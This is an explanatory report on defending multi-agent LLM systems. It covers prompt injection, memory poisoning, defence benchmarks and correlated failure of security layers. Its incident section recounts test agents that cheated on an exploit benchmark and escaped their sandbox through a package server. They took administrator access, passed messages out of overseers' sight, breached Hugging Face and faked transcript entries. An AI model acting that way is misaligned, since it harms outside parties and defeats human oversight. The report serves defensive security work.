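A later layer is also hard to measure when an earlier one has already removed the threat. *MutMem* (2026) reports a test of agent memory in which an unprotected system retrieved poisoned entries for 94 of 100 targets. Adding signed labels to the stored entries removed all the poisoned ones from the results. Adding a detector next changed nothing. The final step withholds poisoned text, but there was none left to withhold, so its value remains unknown.

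A layer sometimes seems to work only because of how it was tested. In *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (2026), a limit on requests per second appeared to prevent the disclosure of confidential data, but only because it cut off the attacker's series of questions before the one that caused the leak. An attacker who sent the questions more slowly would presumably have got past it.

### Delay, blocked work and upkeep

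| Layer | Added delay | Blocked work | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 0.22 milliseconds per tool call with the Agent Identity Protocol, about 6.5 seconds per proof with AgentDID | Agents stop if the issuer stays down until their credentials expire | Registering agents and running the issuer |
| Permissions | 2.6 microseconds per decision with Dantuluri and Sundi's broker | A strict payee list cut completed banking tasks from 100% to 80% | Verifying new accounts and revising rules |
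| Data flow | 0.12 to 0.20 seconds per model call with Sightline, 37% more delay with FlowSeal | FIDES completed 50% of tasks, against 84% for an unprotected agent | Labelling sources and tools, and deciding what to release |
| Network | Under 125 milliseconds to start a microVM | The mail reader can't fetch invoices from download links | Keeping a list of destinations for each agent |
| Tracing | 12.5 to 81.6 microseconds per record | None, unless an alert holds a payment | Storing logs and protecting the confidential data in them |

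Delay should rarely decide which defence to use, because a model takes seconds to respond. Prakash measured the 0.22 milliseconds against a server with no authentication. The designs with the most overhead wait for a blockchain or require more computation from the models. CaMeL, for example, uses 2.82 times as many input tokens as an undefended agent, according to figures collected in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026).

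Blocked work is a larger problem, and data-flow control causes the biggest measured losses, though their size varies a lot between tests. In the figures that Narisetty and colleagues collected, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks with OpenAI's o3, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. In *SecureClaw*'s test, CaMeL completed 29.9% of the harmless tasks.

The drop in completed tasks may be smaller with better models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* also tested 112 tasks in which an orchestrator delegated work to four specialists. Putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Sending instructions and data separately lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, and by 0.85 for the strongest two.

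Upkeep is the hardest to compare, because none of these figures includes the hours people spend on it. It also affects how much legitimate work is blocked, since an outdated payee list stops valid payments.

### The six-agent study

A fair comparison needs the same attacks on the same system. Paul and Nandy did this with their six-agent system and its 14 routes of attack. Paul and Nandy presented the work at AIWILD, a workshop at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded with each defence alone and with all four together:

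| Defence | Through user input | Through tool output | Through messages between agents | Through the orchestrator's coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in prompts only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signed messages with a record of contributors | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Sanitising messages and tool output | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Tools limited by role | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
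| Alerts on unusual communication | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

Each widely quoted reduction covers at most one column. The 91% reduction for signed messages applies only to attacks through messages between agents, which fell from 31% to 2.8%. Signing did nothing against injection through tool output, which is how most attacks on the invoice system would begin.

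Even the 91% is hard to explain. Paul and Nandy attribute it to injected text being unable to forge a signature, but a hijacked agent doesn't need to forge one, because its own program signs what its model writes. They also list only three of the four message attacks as prevented by signing. The fourth, in which an agent floods another with text, succeeded 28% of the time without the defence. If that rate had not changed, the average for the four could not have fallen below 7%.

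Sanitisation's 78% is the reduction in attacks through tool output, from 43% to 9.5%. The sanitiser checks each message's format and length and uses a classifier to find instructions. It would probably miss attack (a), since an account number in the right format isn't an instruction. It also flagged 2.3% of harmless content, and these errors add up over a task with many messages.

The 100% for limited tools means that no agent in the tests managed to call a tool outside its role. But with this defence alone, 34% of injections through tool output and 31% of attacks through messages still succeeded.

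Paul and Nandy report that the overall attack success rate fell from 31.2% to 4.2% with all four defences in place, although their results by category average about 3.2% over the 14 routes. The defences added 225 milliseconds to a task that took 4.8 seconds. The attackers did not adapt their payloads to the new defences, the models date from 2024, and the study did not test network restrictions.

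### Other comparisons on shared tests

*PACE* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) combines a permission check with a data-flow check. Before each tool call, the data-flow check looks for a path from untrusted or secret data to a harmful action, and the permission check compares the call's concrete effects with what the user's request authorises. In tests against other defences on eight benchmarks, PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for lowest in 14. Its task completion rate was at most three percentage points below that of an undefended agent.

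In 1,167 paired cases, most of the security gain came from the effects check, which supports the permissions row's emphasis on exact values and recipients. The result is weaker evidence against data-flow control, because the tested version could restore a call that the path check had blocked if the effects check approved it. Like BARBICAN's classifier, the path check may have added little because the rest of the system could override it.

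Defences can also do much worse outside the setting they were designed for. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted Progent, which writes permission rules for each task, and the main idea of CaMeL to agents that run shell commands. Neither reduced successful attacks by more than chance could explain. Progent also cut completed work by 64% to 75% on three of the four models measured. The CaMeL version only checked commands against a fixed policy, so its result does not apply to the full system.

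Most of these tests use attacks that predate the defence. Narisetty and colleagues warn that such tests have been misleading before. Most of twelve published defences were first reported to let almost no attacks succeed, but most later failed more than 90% of the time against attackers who knew how they worked. Those defences relied on training or filtering rather than on enforcement outside the model.

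Narisetty and colleagues tested whether outside enforcement holds up better by attacking Progent with text written to defeat it. The test used a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Progent had cut the success rate of ordinary attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the targeted attack succeeded 2.6% of the time. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one hand-written attack on one weak model.

### Seven gaps in the published defences

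The four invoice attacks cover only part of what can go wrong. In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) looked for wider gaps in 116 papers published up to April 2026. Chu divides an agent system into seven parts: the underlying model, planning, memory, tools, coordination between agents, outside software and governance. These are targets for attack, so they don't correspond to the five layers of defence.

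Chu also sorts attacks by the time between planting and harm. An attack may take effect at once, later in the same session or in a later session. The fourth group contains attacks that sessions don't bound, such as a hidden trigger in a model's weights or a slow drift in behaviour. Seven parts and four durations make 28 combinations, and Chu found no claimed defence for seven of them:

| Part of the system | Durations with no claimed defence |
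|---|---|
| Underlying model | Later in the session, later sessions, not bounded by sessions |
| Tools | Not bounded by sessions |
| Coordination between agents | Not bounded by sessions |
| Outside software | Later sessions, not bounded by sessions |

Chu finds documented attacks in three of the seven gaps, which cover tools, coordination, and attacks on outside software that take effect in a later session. The true number is probably at least four, since Chu also describes published backdoor attacks on the underlying model, which fall in another of the seven gaps.

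The other 21 combinations may still be unsafe. Chu counted a defence if its authors claimed to cover a combination, even if no one had tested the claim, and calls the map an upper bound. Chu also sorted the papers alone, so another reader might have placed some differently.

The two-day version of attack (a), which passes through shared memory, belongs to a combination with claimed defences. But none of the ten security benchmarks Chu reviewed tests attacks across sessions. Girrens and Wang's extended version of AgentDojo, which is not among the ten, does cover several requests.

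### Closing one route to a harm

Yang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by following attacks through whole systems. They describe each defence by the attack path it targets, what it can observe, where it can intervene, which components it has to trust, and what recovery is possible if it fails. Their main finding is that "local protection does not imply path closure", meaning that blocking one step does not protect a system if the attacker can cause the same harm by another route.

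For example, a rule on mail recipients could stop the report agent from mailing the ledger to outsiders. Even if the rule works perfectly, the accounts agent might still leak parts of the ledger by copying them into the reference fields of payments to a supplier who works with the attacker. Before the company can claim to have prevented the leak, it has to list every permitted way for ledger data to leave and check each one.

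Yang and colleagues also distinguish containing an attack from recovering from it. They found that researchers test recovery less directly than prevention, so there is less evidence about recovery.

### Why the evidence doesn't support a ranking

Yang and colleagues audited 44 works that mainly evaluate the security of multi-agent systems. Thirteen of them calculate an attack success rate, but they count different things. Suppose a task involves 20 messages and each one has an independent 5% chance of hijacking its recipient. One researcher could report a success rate of 5% per message and another 64% per task for the same attack on the same system.

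The evaluations also make the identity layer hard to judge. In 42 of the 44 works, the set of agents stays fixed throughout the test, and the other two allow only limited creation of new agents under a single administrator. Such tests can't show how well an identity system admits a stranger's agent or cuts off one that has left. These are two of the main reasons to have an identity system, so the layer may be more valuable than the results suggest.

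Tracing has a similar problem. Twenty of the works examine full records of what the agents did, but only one builds an explicit provenance graph. The others can show that an attack failed after somebody added a defence, but are less useful for identifying which link the defence broke.

A ranking would also depend on which attacks a company expects. In the invoice table, permissions prevent three of the four attacks and tracing prevents none, but ranking the layers by these counts would treat all four attacks as equally likely and damaging. It would also place the network layer below permissions, although only the network layer stops attack (c).

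## Why several layers can fail together

Suppose five layers can all stop the same attack, and each misses 10% of attempts. If their misses are unrelated, the probability that an attempt gets past all five is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. Few companies check whether the misses are unrelated. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth".

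### The common-cause calculation

Now add a 1% chance of a fault that defeats all five layers at once, such as a stolen administrator account. If c is the chance of that fault and p₁ to p₅ are the layers' own miss rates, then:

miss rate = c + (1 − c) × p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

= 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00001 ≈ 0.01001

The attack now succeeds about once in 100 attempts, 1,000 times as often as before. The shared fault causes about 9% of any single layer's failures but 99.9% of the cases where all five fail together. A sixth layer with the same miss rate would barely reduce the attack's success rate, whereas halving c would nearly halve it.

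This calculation follows the beta factor model from reliability engineering, in which beta is the share of a component's failures that come from a common cause. According to a handbook from the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, the model assumes a common cause disables every component in a group, and leaves out faults that disable only some. Nuclear plants now mostly use more detailed models, but the NRC still considers this one useful when data are scarce, as they are for networks of agents.

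Using different equipment for each layer doesn't always remove the common cause. In 1998, the packing failed in both the motor-driven and the turbine-driven backup water pumps at the Sequoyah nuclear plant. The pumps had different power sources but similar seals.

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) work out two extreme cases for ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten techniques fail together once in ten billion cases. If the failures are perfectly correlated, they all fail together 10% of the time, so nine of them add no protection.

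The multiplication also applies only to layers that can stop the attack in question. Of the five layers around the invoice system, only the network layer can stop attack (c), so if that layer misses 10% of attempts, the combined miss rate is 10%.

### Attackers who adapt

A miss rate describes only the attacks in the test. An attacker who finds one that works can keep using only that one, so a layer that missed 10% of attacks in a test might miss nearly all of that attacker's. The 1% chance of a shared fault is misleading in a similar way. If the fault is a configuration mistake, it is either present or not, and a persistent attacker will search for it.

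In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) measured how much a miss rate depends on the attacker. They put seven safeguards around an open model and attacked each with software that adjusted its requests to get past the safeguard. The best safeguard, a separate classifier, cut the attacker's success rate from 74% to 3%. A second kind of attacker, with a thirtieth of the search budget, succeeded against the same classifier 19% of the time. The "1 in 100" above is therefore useful for comparing designs but doesn't predict how often a company will lose money.

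### What the layers share

In the invoice system, a shared fault could come from any of these:

- **One identity issuer.** If an attacker controlled it, the bank interface would accept a false accounts agent, the permission system would give it tokens, and the log would blame the real one.
- **One gateway.** If a single program checks tool calls, holds the credentials, filters destinations and writes the log, one flaw in it can disable four layers.
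- **One administrator account.** Whoever controls it can add a payee, change a taint label, open the firewall and delete the evidence.
- **One model as both agent and checker.** Text that misleads the agent may also mislead the checker.

Using a different model as the checker helps less than it might seem. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a test by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in the 1980s, in which separately written programs for the same task failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. The paper also cites a recent study of code written by twelve language models. Taking a majority vote among five of the models' programs improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently. The paper cites other work that found models' errors become more alike as the models improve.

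Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested whether checks on agents' actions fail together. The test used 560 actions that a system should block, four language models as judges, and 174 fixed rules that match patterns in an action's text.

| Layers | Predicted joint misses if independent | Actual joint misses |
|---|---|---|
| Two model judges, each missing 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed rules missing 13.4%, and one judge missing 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

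Yang converts such results into a number of equivalent independent layers:

n = ln(joint miss rate) ÷ ln(average miss rate)

The average is the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates. For the two judges in the table, n is about 1.3. Under a stricter count that treated referring an action to a human as a miss, pairs of judges were worth 1.2 to 1.4 layers, and the rules with one judge 1.9 to 2.1. Judges from different vendors did no better than judges from the same vendor once Yang left out a judge with poorly documented results.

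All five layers together missed two of the 560 actions, or 1 in 280. Multiplying their individual miss rates under the stricter count gives about 1 in 26,000. Two misses are too few for a precise estimate, but the gap is large.

The fixed rules missed 53% of the dangerous actions in a separate set of cases about cloud services and access credentials, so a layer can fail independently of the others and still not be much use. Yang also didn't test an attacker who adapts, and anyone who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them.

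### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No outsider had hijacked them. According to OpenAI's technical report, they were looking for ways to cheat on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software flaws. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another, 93% were among those 198.

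To measure what the models could do without restraint, OpenAI had switched off its production safeguards for these tests, as AISI had switched off misuse filters for its own tests that month. OpenAI's decision removed several layers at once, including classifiers that block dangerous requests, instructions to stay within bounds, and a second model that reviews risky tool calls. In experiments after the incident, restoring the production instructions and the software around the model cut attempts to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold in some cases.

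The remaining layers depended heavily on one component, a package server called Artifactory. OpenAI ran it so that agents could install software without contacting the public internet themselves. During May and June it came to serve three other purposes:

- **A common credential.** Many test runs used the same credential for the server. In late June, agents exploited a flaw that turned this ordinary access into administrator access.
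- **A place to leave messages.** Agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart could write to the server and read what others had written. They used it to share techniques and stolen credentials.
- **A route out of the network.** The sandboxes had no direct internet access, but the server did, and agents got it to make requests on their behalf.

An internal team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the server to communicate and to move through the network. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that the run didn't need to stop.

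The agents' activity overloaded the server, and it became unavailable on 4 July. Responders found the administrator-level compromise the next day, took the server offline and built a new one. They removed the shared credential from new runs and blocked the known route to administrator access. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July.

By 8 July, agents had reached the internet again through the new server and set up another message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that they could post there with only the permissions needed to install packages. The repair had addressed the common credential, but agents still shared a server through which they could pass messages and reach the internet.

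METR counted about 1,200 agents on the main message board between 8 and 13 July. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. From 11 July, agents ran their own code on 41 of the company's servers, and they downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI received another alert on 19 July and began stopping the tests that day. It connected its agents to the breach on 20 July, more than three weeks after the alert on 27 June.

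### What OpenAI replaced

OpenAI doesn't organise its remedies by the five layers, but they correspond fairly closely:

| Layer | What failed | What OpenAI changed or announced |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Many runs shared one credential, so the server couldn't distinguish between them | Removed the shared credential from new runs, and later removed the server from this research environment |
| Permissions | Agents could write to the server as well as install packages, and ordinary access led to administrator access | Restricted the requests agents could make before removing the server, and is limiting access to other supporting services |
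| Data flow | Isolated agents could pass messages, files and credentials to one another | Disabled 311 repositories used for messages, and is isolating or replacing services that could be used the same way |
| Network | A permitted service gave agents an indirect route to the internet | Virtual machines for high-risk code, with separate network controls at the sandbox and in the wider cluster |
| Tracing | People saw an alert and let the run continue | Wider monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions, and a rule to pause a run after a severe alert unless staff can show within 30 minutes that it is false |

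OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company's current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. This monitoring uses a model to read other agents' written reasoning, and OpenAI had already used it elsewhere, but not on these tests. The estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI made the monitor better at finding this kind of behaviour after studying the incident. An earlier alert also wouldn't have helped if staff had again let the run continue, so the 30-minute rule is at least as important as the monitor.

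The agents may also have altered the records that the monitor reads. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it reviewed contained faked entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. The faking was all small in scale. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its monitors read. METR and OpenAI may be describing different records, but METR's finding supports keeping some logs where agents can't alter them.

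METR did not examine OpenAI's planned remedies, so the public evidence that they work comes from OpenAI.

OpenAI concludes that each security goal needs "multiple, overlapping, and independent security controls" for preventing, detecting and limiting an attack. Its own environment had several controls, and some of them worked. On 9 July, for example, the outbound network controls blocked an agent's attempt to reach the internet. The agent then went through the package server, which those controls allowed.

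### The case against adding layers

Every new layer adds software that can be attacked. The package server was meant to protect the system by keeping sandboxes from contacting public software sites directly, but it became the way out of those sandboxes. Monitoring tools create a similar risk. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that on 19 July the agents read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for its monitoring tool.

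More layers also mean more settings that somebody can get wrong. OpenAI acknowledges that gaps often come from human error or several seemingly unrelated changes. Layers can also block more legitimate work together than tests of each layer suggest. Alotaibi and Ahmed predicted from such tests that their seven safeguards together would refuse 60% of harmless requests, but the assembled system refused 83%.

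The common-cause formula shows when this objection is right. Suppose each layer misses 10% of attacks. With one layer, the chance of a fault that defeats the whole defence is 1%, and each added layer raises it by 0.1 percentage points.

| Change | Miss rate before | Miss rate after |
|---|---|---|
| From one layer to two | 10.9% | 2.1% |
| From five layers to six | 1.4% | 1.5% |

The second layer is well worth its added risk, while the sixth makes the system slightly less safe. The 0.1-point figure is invented, and a simple firewall on separate hardware might add much less risk than a gateway that holds every credential. But in this example, each extra independent layer brings a tenth of the benefit of the one before it and adds the same risk, so a company that already has several layers will usually gain more by separating them than by adding another.

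OpenAI added monitoring and a second set of network controls. It also removed the package server from the affected research environment, which eliminated a shared fault without adding a new target.

At the invoice company, separation could mean that whoever can change the payee list cannot change the firewall or delete logs. The bank could also enforce its own payment limit, so that a compromised gateway couldn't raise it. The company would have more accounts and rules to maintain, but no new software would have to read untrusted text.

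### Testing for independence

A company can begin by listing what each layer depends on. The NRC names four factors that can make components fail together: service conditions, environment, design or manufacturer, and maintenance. For agents, the equivalents would include the data a layer reads, the machine it runs on, the model or software it uses, and the people who can change it. Anything listed under two layers could make both fail.

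The company can then give a tester control of each shared part, one at a time, and see which layers still work. For example, the tester might use the gateway's administrator account to try to pay an unverified supplier, reach an unapproved address and erase the record of both. If all three attempts succeed, the company effectively has one layer instead of three. Such a test on OpenAI's package server could have shown that fixing the credential didn't close the route to the internet.

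To compare layers that make decisions, the company should run the same attacks through all of them and record every answer, even after one layer has refused. It can then compare the joint misses with the product of the separate miss rates. For two layers, Alotaibi and Ahmed give the exact relationship:

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two layers' misses. If each layer misses 10% of cases and ρ is 0, both miss 1% of cases. If ρ is 0.43, the median for pairs of judges under Yang's stricter count, both miss about 4.9%.

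The failures of two layers can be highly correlated even if the layers share no part, because some attacks are hard for any defence to stop. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack twice against a model with no safeguards, and the results of the two runs had a correlation of 0.62. No pair of safeguards had a correlation clearly above that. Whatever the cause, the joint miss rate still measures how much protection the company has.

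Improving one layer may not improve the whole defence. Yang added a pack of rules for cloud services, which cut the rule layer's misses from 13.9% to 11.1% under the stricter count. But the new rules caught nothing that had got past any combination of three judges. Miss rates also depend on what counts as stopping an action. One judge missed 1.4% of dangerous actions if referrals to a human counted, and 9.8% if they didn't. The lower figure holds only if a human is available and does not approve requests out of habit.

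The last test is to have an adaptive attacker target the assembled system. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment, estimates based on separate tests were too low in every case where the data allowed a comparison. OpenAI plans to use its own models to attack its research environments continuously. This should find many mistakes quickly, but testers built on the same models as the defences may miss the same things the defences miss, so the company would also need human testers or different tools.

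No practical test can confirm a miss rate of 1 in 100,000 by counting misses. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher, a company would need to run about 300,000 independent attacks without a single miss. With Yang's 560 cases, even a perfect score would have been consistent with a miss rate of about 1 in 190.
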